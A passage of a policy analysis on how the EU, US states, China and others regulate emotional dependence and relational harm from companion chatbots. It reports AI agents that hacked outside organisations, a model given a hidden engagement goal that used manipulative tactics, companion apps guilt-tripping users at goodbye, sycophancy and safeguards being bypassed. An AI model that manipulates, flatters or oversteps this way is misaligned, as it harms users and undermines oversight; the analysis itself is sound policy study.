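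On a strict reading, emotional dependence fails at this point, because older and smaller models can also cause it. The experts who chaired the drafting would probably agree. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. They also urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

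There is a case for reading the code more loosely. Dependence in general may not require an advanced model, but dependence across a whole population might. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots because these products are good at homework, programming and advice, and some then start confiding in a product they never chose as a companion. On this view, reach is partly a result of capability. Signatories to the code must also take a precautionary approach where the science is incomplete. The code's examples include child sexual abuse material, which much weaker models can produce, so it can't be meant to exclude every risk that small models share.

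That last point is weaker than it looks, because the examples are only candidates, and developers may be expected to reject some after considering them. The argument about reach is better, but it depends on how much of a chatbot's popularity comes from its abilities rather than from price, habit or being first. The strict reading seems closer to the text. A developer could reasonably adopt the looser one for a widely used general-purpose chatbot, but it would be hard to argue that the code requires it to. A developer that rejects public mental health as a risk must still describe to the EU's AI Office how it identified its risks, so it can't ignore the subject.

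If a developer did accept dependence as a systemic risk, the code would handle it rather well. For risks outside the fixed four, a signatory may use other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. A minimum score on a test of emotional reliance could presumably be one such criterion. The code also treats a material change in a model's propensities as a possible reason to reassess it, even if its capabilities stay the same. If a deliberate change triggers a reassessment, the developer has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change. That could catch an update that made a chatbot sycophantic. Google's framework, by contrast, calls for a fresh assessment of a later version only when its capabilities or performance have materially increased.

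### Reports of deaths and serious mental harm

The code's rules on serious incidents cover relational harm more directly. A signatory must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. The involvement may be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Because the wording doesn't require the harm to fall under a systemic risk, a developer could have to report a suicide even if it had decided that public mental health was not a systemic risk of its model.

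The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Later the company has to add an analysis of the outputs that contributed to the harm and any pattern it has noticed, including near misses. Signatories are also supposed to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, so they can't rely only on bereaved families to contact them.

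A company must consider reported incidents when it lists candidate risks, and a serious incident may require it to revisit its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. If reports of psychosis or suicide accumulated, the company would find it harder to justify leaving mental health off the list. This is probably the strongest argument for using the existing system, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the harm.

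Incident reporting works better for crises than for dependence. Other people notice a suicide or a psychiatric admission, but the company may never learn that a user has gradually dropped their friends, and it isn't clear when that user's loneliness would become serious harm to health. The report should also include the dates on which the incident began and ended, although approximate dates will do.

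Official guidance doesn't settle such questions. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). But the draft guidance on serious incidents that the Commission published that September (European Commission, 2025) covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and doesn't address the duty on general-purpose models.

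The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and mentions extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

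The enforcement that has drawn the most attention is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the requests to the companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Monitoring could reveal relational harm, but capability tiers already address incidents of this kind. The EU acted more directly on wellbeing under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that applies to ChatGPT because of its user numbers, as The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported.

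### Harm without a malicious user

The main objection is that manipulation tiers concern people deliberately using a model to harm others. Google's definition of misuse makes this explicit, and King describes the experiments as a simulation of misuse. Relational harm usually involves no attacker for misuse safeguards to stop. Classifying relational harm as manipulation could also blur a category that developers need for propaganda and fraud.

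The best reply comes from DeepMind's own experiments. The model given only a hidden goal represents cases where the instructions "may appear innocuous" because they merely state an aim. A companion app could easily be such a case. Without any malice, its provider might tell the model to keep users engaged, a goal that can conflict with their interests, and leave it to find out what works without ever mentioning guilt or fear. In the policy studies, the model given only a goal used manipulative tactics in about one reply in eleven, and it changed minds about as well as the model with manipulative instructions.

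Tiers can also cover harm that nobody intends, and some already do. Loss of control is one of the EU code's four fixed risks, and it may arise from the model's own tendencies. Google can accept a model that has reached its tracked level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The EU code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", whether or not anyone intended it. A chatbot that keeps confirming a user's delusions comes close to that definition.

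This reply shows that tiers don't inherently need a malicious user. But Google's current wording still requires a threat actor, and the reply is less convincing for a chatbot that has no hidden goal and is simply too agreeable. To cover that case, Google would have to add a tracked level for manipulation, name companionship as a high-stakes context, and judge models by their behaviour, as it does for misalignment. Almost any modern chatbot would cross the capability threshold, so the assessment would depend mainly on how the model treats people.

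A developer might still want that test inside its tier framework, where a bad result could delay a release. A binding minimum score on a separate test could also delay a release, so the choice between the two is partly about how to classify the test. Neither would help people whose companions run on small models from companies that have no framework and fall outside the EU code's safety chapter.

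## The case for regulating product design instead of model capability

Two companies can build companion chatbots on the same model, one that says goodnight when its user logs off and one that begs her to stay. A capability tier would put both in the same class, but people who favour regulating product design think the law should address the difference between them. Their rules would cover a companion app however small its model, and whether or not its maker has a safety framework. Many lawmakers have taken this approach. JCOTS counted 16 chatbot bills that American states enacted between January and July 2026, and in September the European Commission proposed rules against designs likely to make children emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

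### From design to harm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces harms to users back to company decisions. In its account, causes such as commercial incentives, short design cycles or training a model to maximise engagement give a companion certain traits, which lead to harms such as reduced autonomy or poorer relationships with other people.

One of the traits is that the relationship has no natural end. Friends move away or lose touch, but a companion can stay available for as long as its provider keeps it running. Some Replika users feel guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions, and some companions have described themselves as hurt or afraid when users did so. Programming the companion to die would be a crude remedy, since children were distressed when their Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. But some well-kept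 Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could end a relationship with a similarly happy story.

Knox and colleagues say a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Defenders of companion apps usually make only the first comparison. Under the second, an app that cheers up a lonely man can still harm him if it discourages him from seeing his brother and a better app would not have. This standard is demanding, since somebody can nearly always imagine a better product, although Knox and colleagues limit it to substantial harms. They present most of their causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

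The features that worry supporters of design regulation are common. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) examined five of the most popular apps and found 276 dark patterns (design tricks that serve the company at the user's expense) and 171 instances of human-like presentation. Goutbeek (2026), writing for the European Policy Centre, argues that whether companions help or hurt depends heavily on such design choices. The lab's counts don't measure how these features affect users.

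### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues had a language model pose as a user, chat with the apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. Five of the apps replied with a manipulative message 37% of the time on average. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others implied that the companion needed the user, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve users' wellbeing, sent no manipulative replies.

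The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, comparing ordinary farewells with manipulative ones. The manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, so some people apparently stayed to argue. The multiple is so large partly because people who get a polite goodbye have little reason to write more. The experiments measured only how long people stayed in one conversation, so they don't show that anyone became dependent.

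Still, the study is useful to advocates of design rules because it identifies a behaviour that serves the company, that users resent, and that at least one company avoided. But it can't show how much of the difference between apps came from their instructions and how much from the underlying models.

### Three kinds of rule and a general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues compared Australia's online safety code, the laws that New York and California passed in 2025, and OpenAI's own measures. They sorted these measures into three groups: "locks and blocks", those aimed at the relationship, and accountability.

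Australia's code restricts who can use chatbots and what the chatbots can produce. Providers must assess the risk that their system will generate restricted content, such as encouragement of self-harm. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages, and if it is medium, they may instead reduce the risk of harmful outputs. Penalties can reach AUD 49.9 million. The code also covers platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, which must require their customers to comply. But it contains few measures that address users' relationships with chatbots.

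The simplest measure against relational harms is a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Fraser and colleagues think this is worth doing because it costs little, but they don't expect much from it, since people can become deeply attached to something they know is software. They find OpenAI's approach more promising. It includes moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and, for a child, alerting a parent. But nobody outside the company can enforce these measures or see how well they work, so Fraser and colleagues also want accountability. Australia requires complaint systems, annual reports and dedicated safety staff, and California gives injured users a right to sue.

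Fraser and colleagues would combine all of this and add a general duty of care that would require companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They base this duty on the imbalance of power between providers, who profit when users rely on them, and the users, families and public services that bear the consequences if that reliance goes wrong. Many areas of law already impose extra obligations on those who benefit from other people's reliance, and Fraser and colleagues see no reason to exempt companion providers.

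An open-ended duty could cover a harm that no legislator had listed. A provider couldn't escape it by showing that its model was below a threshold, or even that it had followed every specific rule. But a provider wouldn't know beforehand exactly what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for detail, as they did in the UK, where a proposed duty of care for online platforms turned into fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. They propose that regulators and industry write guidance together, without making compliance a complete defence. They leave the details to future work.

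The duty looks more useful as a fallback than as a replacement for specific rules. A court could use it to judge a company that ignored months of warnings about its chatbot, but it would be less helpful to an engineer deciding whether an update is too affectionate.

### What American states require

State laws are mostly more modest. All twelve laws compared in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include limits on sexual content, rewards for continued use and emotional manipulation. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. States emphasize children for political as well as medical reasons. A White House executive order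 discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, became the model for several other states. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises SB 243's main duties. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them. Almost all of these duties concern emergencies and forbidden content, so an operator could comply fully and still run a chatbot that makes a teenager feel guilty for ending a conversation.

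SB 1119, a newer California law, comes closer to regulating the relationship between user and chatbot. According to a CalMatters summary published before the bill became law, operators will have to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, starting in July 2027. Independent auditors will check compliance. Because the rule covers substantial modifications, it could apply to an update that made a chatbot more sycophantic without making it more capable.

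### New York's list and Connecticut's capability test

New York has gone furthest in regulating how a chatbot behaves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026 (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors from January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). Some of the bans are familiar, covering sexual content and the encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Others cover everyday companionship. The chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not encourage secrecy or isolation.

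This amounts to regulating propensities directly. No one has to show that the model is powerful, or even that a child was harmed. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can add to the list other features that simulate companionship.

The law's weakness is that it has no obvious tolerance for error. A feature is unsafe if it produces the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single flattering reply might break the law, and developers can't guarantee that a language model will never produce one. California instead requires operators to take reasonable measures. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, of a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of them for sharing something difficult. This message could be encouragement or illegal flattery. A sensible prosecutor would ignore one such message, but companies that fear a stricter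 prosecutor may make their chatbots cold.

Connecticut took a different approach, which does include a capability test. Tobey and colleagues report that a company there may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Unlike the thresholds in company frameworks, this test concerns things most chatbots can do, such as encouraging a child to keep a secret, and children can't use a product that fails it. A weaker model could fail more easily than a stronger one if its safeguards were worse.

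Read literally, the test might exclude almost every chatbot, because the AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it examined. The word "foreseeable" makes the test more workable, since a company could argue that it is responsible only for what a child might plausibly encounter, not for what an expert extracted after hours of effort. But then the test depends on how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use, which is much closer to propensity than to capability as the frameworks use the term.

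### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS, although the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee reported the bill with its text rewritten in May 2026 (US Senate, *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures*, 2026). The CHATBOT Act relies on parents and would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account (eWeek, *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*).

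A House bill from two Democrats fits the design view best. Whitford (2026) reports that it would make developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence. Another House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, mainly requires disclosures, break reminders and crisis policies, and it would stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers. If Congress passed it instead, it might override parts of the stricter state laws.

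### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

Article 14 of the European Commission's proposal of 17 September 2026 would cover both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess risks before deployment, and monitor them afterwards. A social network or game couldn't switch such a chatbot on automatically or display it prominently.

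Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the aim more broadly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. As Roeingh reads the provision itself, a chatbot may still be friendly, and even a companion, as long as its design doesn't turn companionship into dependence.

Very small and small firms would have to predict the harms of their chatbots but would be exempt from monitoring the chatbots after release. This exemption weakens one of the main advantages of design rules over capability tiers, which is that they reach small companies. Dependence also takes time to appear, so a company with a few employees and a great many lonely teenage users wouldn't have to check for it when it is most likely to show.

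The other gap, as Roeingh points out, is that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training, which is a source of sycophancy. An app provider that uses another company's model can change the model's instructions or switch models, but may be unable to remove a tendency the developer built in. JCOTS recommends making both developers and deployers responsible. That is probably necessary for sycophancy, so design rules can't leave out the model altogether.

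### Telling attachment from dependence

A child can confide in the same chatbot every day and feel better without coming to harm. Roeingh doubts that providers can predict when such a habit will become dependence, especially since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The EU text requires someone to identify that point, whereas New York avoids the problem by restricting relationship-like behaviour whether or not it leads to dependence.

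Making chatbots less human-like doesn't solve this. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a companion needs some human-likeness to work. Users also tend to see human qualities in anything that converses with them, whatever its designers intended. Teo and colleagues suspect that both the benefits and the harms grow as a chatbot becomes more human-like. If so, no degree of human-likeness would preserve all the benefits and remove all the harms.

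The most practical first step is for regulators to ban tactics that a good companion doesn't need, which they can do without deciding how much attachment is too much. A chatbot can comfort a child without objecting when she leaves, claiming that nobody else understands her, or telling her to hide their conversations. For harder cases, it helps to use Knox and colleagues' distinction between what a person wants now and what that person wants to want. A smoker who hopes to quit, for example, may still ask for a cigarette. Similarly, a chatbot that helps a user keep her resolution to spend less time with it respects her choices better than one that always answers her latest message.

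That still leaves patience, warmth and constant availability, which are central to the product but also a plausible route to dependence. To address these, a regulator may have to look at users as well as features. One bill introduced in Virginia would have required large chatbot operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. This approach addresses the harm more directly than any list of features could, but it requires companies to monitor their customers' emotional lives and assumes that they can recognise dependence.

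### Memory

Memory makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user. The proposed EU rules would stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, because persistent memory can accumulate sensitive details and reinforce harmful patterns. New York restricts the use of information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life if the chatbot learned it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

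But a chatbot also needs memory to detect a crisis. Suppose a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday night and asks on Tuesday which bridges near him are open to pedestrians. Without a record of Monday's conversation, the chatbot will treat the question as harmless. Article 14 makes an exception where reusing information is necessary for safety, but New York's provision on memory does not. Brinsa repeats another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier information to warn her.

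The statute also doesn't define "session," so it's unclear how long the chatbot may use a disclosure. If closing the app ends a session, the chatbot would have to stop using the disclosure within minutes. If a session can last all day, the twelve-hour limit would usually determine when that use has to stop.

The EU's exception is clearly better, but its drawback is that the provider must store Monday's conversation, or at least analyse it and record a warning, to know on Tuesday that it matters. A narrow version could keep only a short record of serious risks and use it only to handle emergencies, so the chatbot wouldn't greet the boy by recalling his favourite song. That would preserve most of the safety value of memory with much less of the intimacy, but the record would contain the most private thing the boy had ever told the chatbot.

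### Which chatbots count as companions

A law on companion chatbots has to define them, and small differences in wording determine whether it covers ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues compare two exemptions from 2025. New York excluded tools "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks such as research or improving efficiency, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT. California excluded only systems "used only for" such purposes, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT.

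Surveys of young people support JCOTS's view that distinguishing companion chatbots from general-purpose ones is of little help to lawmakers. Its report cites a British survey in which 78% of teenagers who use AI companions named ChatGPT as their preferred one. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it.

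The same JCOTS report contains the best opposing evidence. Researchers posing as adolescents in health emergencies tested 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companions. They referred the user to specific sources of help in 73% of cases, compared with 11% for companions. The companion label is therefore a useful warning of risk, even if it is a poor way to define which products a law covers.

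A broad definition, with duties that vary among the chatbots it covers, could accommodate both findings. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots whose operators demonstrate good safeguards, or whose structure limits the risk, for instance if they can't hold a conversation for more than three hours or carry memories between conversations. The UK government's plan also focuses on features. Tech Policy Press reports that the government intends to restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots in general, though it isn't clear what that phrase includes.

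S9051B has a very wide definition, covering any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. That exemption is a capability test, and it favours narrow systems over versatile ones. A tutoring program built on a general model would have to refuse every question outside its subject or comply with the whole list.

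### What users could lose

Many people find companion chatbots helpful. Teo and colleagues note reports that the chatbots ease loneliness and may in some cases have prevented suicides, and that most documented interactions do no harm. Removing features can also hurt the people a rule is meant to protect. Some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less intimate. Fraser and colleagues want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

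Business groups also argue that broad rules will deprive people of ordinary services. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, warned that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew their products. This concern is reasonable for New York's definition but less so for design rules in general. An AI tutor can explain fractions without claiming to have feelings, although it may struggle to avoid anything that resembles flattery.

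ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) would rely more on parents, because parental controls can reflect differences between families. But parents often don't know what their children are doing. In the survey Galissaire describes, 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Parental controls also don't change how a companion behaves towards a lonely adult.

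Most of the stricter rules apply only to minors, so lonely adults would keep their companions. In New York, an adult must pass an age check before a chatbot may use the restricted features, and operators must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that preserves the user's anonymity. Limiting the stricter rules to minors also leaves adults largely unprotected, although JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors.

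JCOTS proposes a compromise for adults. Every chatbot would start with limited sycophancy, no romance and little imitation of human feeling, and users who wanted more intimacy could create an account and turn it on. This would keep the benefits of intimacy available without exposing people who only want help with a task such as a spreadsheet to it. It would help users who are already attached the least, because they have the strongest reason to turn everything on.

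## The case for licences and for tiers based on use, age or number of users

Most American laws on companion chatbots let a company launch its product first and answer for the product's behaviour later. Some people think that is too late. They agree with the AI companies that somebody should examine a product before its release, but they would sort products by what people use them for, how old the users are or how many there are, rather than by capability. Medicines regulators do something similar. The rules for a sleeping pill depend on who will take it and what its maker claims it does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated its chemistry is.

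Each scheme needs a trigger, a fact about the product that makes the duties apply. If the company controls that fact, as it controls its own advertising, it can sometimes avoid the duties by changing its wording.

### The EU AI Act's classes of use

Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices outright and puts others, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit, in a high-risk class. Some of the remaining systems are subject to disclosure duties, and the rest to almost no duties. Fraser and colleagues note that until recently regulators treated companion chatbots as a "low-risk" application with only basic transparency duties under Article 50. The provider has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, which most of them know already. Software that ranks CVs therefore faces much stricter rules than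 companion chatbots do.

If lawmakers moved companions into the high-risk class, providers would have to manage foreseeable risks, keep technical records, arrange human oversight and assess compliance before putting the product on the market, whatever the size of the underlying model. For most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, so this would not be a licence. Human oversight would also be awkward, since somebody would have to read at least some very private conversations.

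The European Commission probably couldn't make this change alone. It can add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas the Act already names, and companionship isn't one of them. Some companions may already be high-risk, because the list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data. That seems to cover a companion that infers a user's mood from the sound of her voice, but not one that infers it from what she types.

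The Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If companionship became a high-risk use, a company could try to market its affectionate persona as a storytelling game or a language tutor instead. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques would still apply whatever the company called its product, but a regulator would have to show that the technique distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

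A company can relabel a chatbot's use more easily than its users' ages. In November 2025 the European Parliament called, in a non-binding resolution, for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. Such a rule would still require companies to find out how old their users are and lawmakers to decide which chatbots count as companions.

### Safety levels for mental health

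In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, the mental health clinician Grant Brenner compares the present situation to selling powerful medicines over the counter. Brenner proposes six levels based on clinical roles, using the format of Anthropic's original safety levels, with conditions that tighten as a system takes on more of a clinician's work.

| Level | What the system does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
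| 1. No clinical relevance | Helps with everyday tasks | Basic AI ethics guidelines, no mental health restrictions |
| 2. Informational use only | Provides mental health education and resources | Medical disclaimers, expert review, no personalised advice |
| 3. Supportive interaction tools | Offers supportive conversation, mood tracking and links to crisis services | Human oversight, no use in settings for severely ill patients |
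| 4. Clinical adjunct systems | Supports clinical decisions and carries out structured assessments | Licensed professionals only, clinical validation, transparent algorithms |
| 5. Autonomous mental health agents | Gives personalised therapeutic guidance | Care shared with a human, mandatory oversight, limited autonomy |
| 6. Experimental superalignment zone | Uses advanced therapeutic reasoning, with unknown capabilities | Research settings only, international oversight, a moratorium on deployment |

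The scale would be useful to a hospital deciding what to buy. Brenner also takes dependence seriously, naming it as a risk at levels 2 and 5. Capability becomes a factor again only at level 6, where nobody knows what the system can do.

Brenner puts general-purpose AI at level 1, which would leave the chatbots that worry him most with no mental health restrictions. His case for the levels starts from people who use ordinary language models for psychological support, and he cites a survey in which 48.7% of 499 Americans had done so in the past year. (Pew's figure for all adults was 10%, so these respondents were probably not typical.) A romantic companion is also hard to place, because it offers neither therapy nor health information, and its maker would naturally choose level 1.

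Brenner calls the model preliminary and wants a panel of experts to develop it. One fix would be to assign levels by how people use a chatbot. If a large enough share of conversations on a general chatbot concerned distress, it would move to level 3 regardless of what its maker intended. OpenAI already estimates such shares for ChatGPT, so the idea is feasible, at least for a large company.

*Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) ranks systems by autonomy, roughly how much of the work a system does without a human. It combines these levels with ethical requirements and default behaviours for AI agents that support people's mental health. A companion would probably rank high on this scale, since no clinician joins its conversations, even though it would rank low on Brenner's. Its maker could still deny that it offers mental health support.

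Their experiment is a good reason to test products whatever their label. Clinicians wrote 16 questions reflecting conditions such as psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, and graded the answers of 14 models as safe, unsafe or borderline. Ten were off-the-shelf and four had extra training. None matched the standard of human professionals, and most could have harmed someone in an emergency. Some answers were too cautious and others were sycophantic. Transluce found that newer models handle obvious crises much better, so the scores are out of date. But a scheme that exempted general-purpose models in 2024 would have exempted models that failed this test.

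### China's rules on human-like services

China combines several triggers. Five government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text. The rules cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, and educational and research tools are exempt only if they involve no such interaction, so the rules as written still cover a companion that its provider calls a study aid.

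The provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) takes this to mean before the launch. The provider must do another assessment if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, if new technology brings about a major change, or if there is a risk to national security or the public interest. Small providers must therefore do the first assessment too, and the number of users affects only whether they must repeat it.

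That second assessment is probably better for catching dependence. It has to cover how many people use the service, how long they spend on it, how old they are, what they complain about and how the provider deals with users in extreme distress. Almost none of this information exists at launch, but a company with 100,000 monthly users can see how many of them talk to the chatbot for five hours a night. The trigger for major changes is weaker because it refers to new technologies or applications, so an ordinary round of retraining that made a chatbot more flattering might not count.

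The scheme is not quite a licence, because the provider files a report but doesn't have to wait for approval. But app stores must check that a service has done its assessment and must act against apps that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them. For a company that reaches its customers through app stores, the effect may be much the same as that of a licence.

Several duties deal directly with dependence. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and his colleagues found in American apps.

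The rules also come close to banning sycophancy by name, though translations differ on how much a regulator would have to prove. In City-Yuwa's version, a provider may not pander to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This wording seems to require proof of the pandering, the dependence or addiction, and the damage. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts "or" between these elements, so excessive pandering alone would break the rule. The stricter reading would be far easier to enforce, because a tester can observe flattery in an afternoon, while damage to a friendship may take a year to show.

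Accounts also differ on reminders. Latham & Watkins describe a notice every two hours for users who seem dependent. According to City-Yuwa's translation and 杨's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), the notice goes to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break. If the second account is right, this duty doesn't require the provider to recognise dependence.

For minors, the rules depend on both age and the type of relationship. No one under 18 may have a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship with a chatbot. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must take steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits, reminders of reality and controls that let parents block particular characters. Users of all ages must register and supply information such as an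 emergency contact, whom the provider must alert if the user's life appears to be in danger.

A company might still rename a virtual girlfriend a "study partner" without changing its personality. The wording about similar intimate relationships should make this evasion difficult, but a regulator would have to look at the conversations to detect it.

### What happened when the Chinese rules took effect

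While the rules were still a draft, Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the burden they imposed would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The largest companies reacted by making their general chatbots less like companions. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing features that let users give a chatbot a name, a fixed persona and a tone of voice. People had used these features for tutors and assistants as well as companions. Tencent had removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June.

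The timing suggests that the rules were the main cause, although Doubao told users only about "product function adjustments". Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) adds that companies had already begun tightening controls, mainly because of sexually suggestive chats.

Some users moved to other chatbots. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app, and the operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen. Some of those operators began to check identities. Regulators may have wanted this shift, since people who want a companion now get one from a service that has accepted the duties of a companion provider. But users could be worse off if the specialised apps handle emergencies badly, as companion apps did in the American tests that JCOTS cites.

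Others lost something they valued, and by September some were describing an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Providers must give notice before they end a service, but notice does little for someone about to lose a companion. A regulator who believes that people become dependent on these products should expect a sudden withdrawal to hurt users.

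Removing personas also doesn't settle whether Doubao is still a companion for some users, because a person can confide every night in a chatbot that has no name. The general chatbot may still be covered if continuing emotional interaction depends on what users do, but it probably isn't if that depends on what the company offers.

The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules on similar grounds in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the key concepts need better definitions and that direct and indirect providers should have different duties, which matters when one company trains the model and another runs the app. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single criterion, and would consider mental state too. That would fit relational harm better, because a depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk than a cheerful 16-year-old, but the provider would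 need to know which users are depressed.

### Australia's risk classes

Australia's risk classes depend on how likely a chatbot is to produce restricted content. A provider can move to a lower class, and so avoid having to check ages, by filtering the chatbot's outputs. This is a good incentive to limit restricted content. But a chatbot that never produces such content could still persuade a teenager that nobody else understands him, and that would not raise its risk class.

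China's assessment covers more of the relevant factors, including hours of use and the ages of users, but Australia's penalties are far heavier. The top Chinese fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), a negligible sum for ByteDance. Chinese regulators can also order a service to close, which is a more serious penalty.

### Licences for the most capable models

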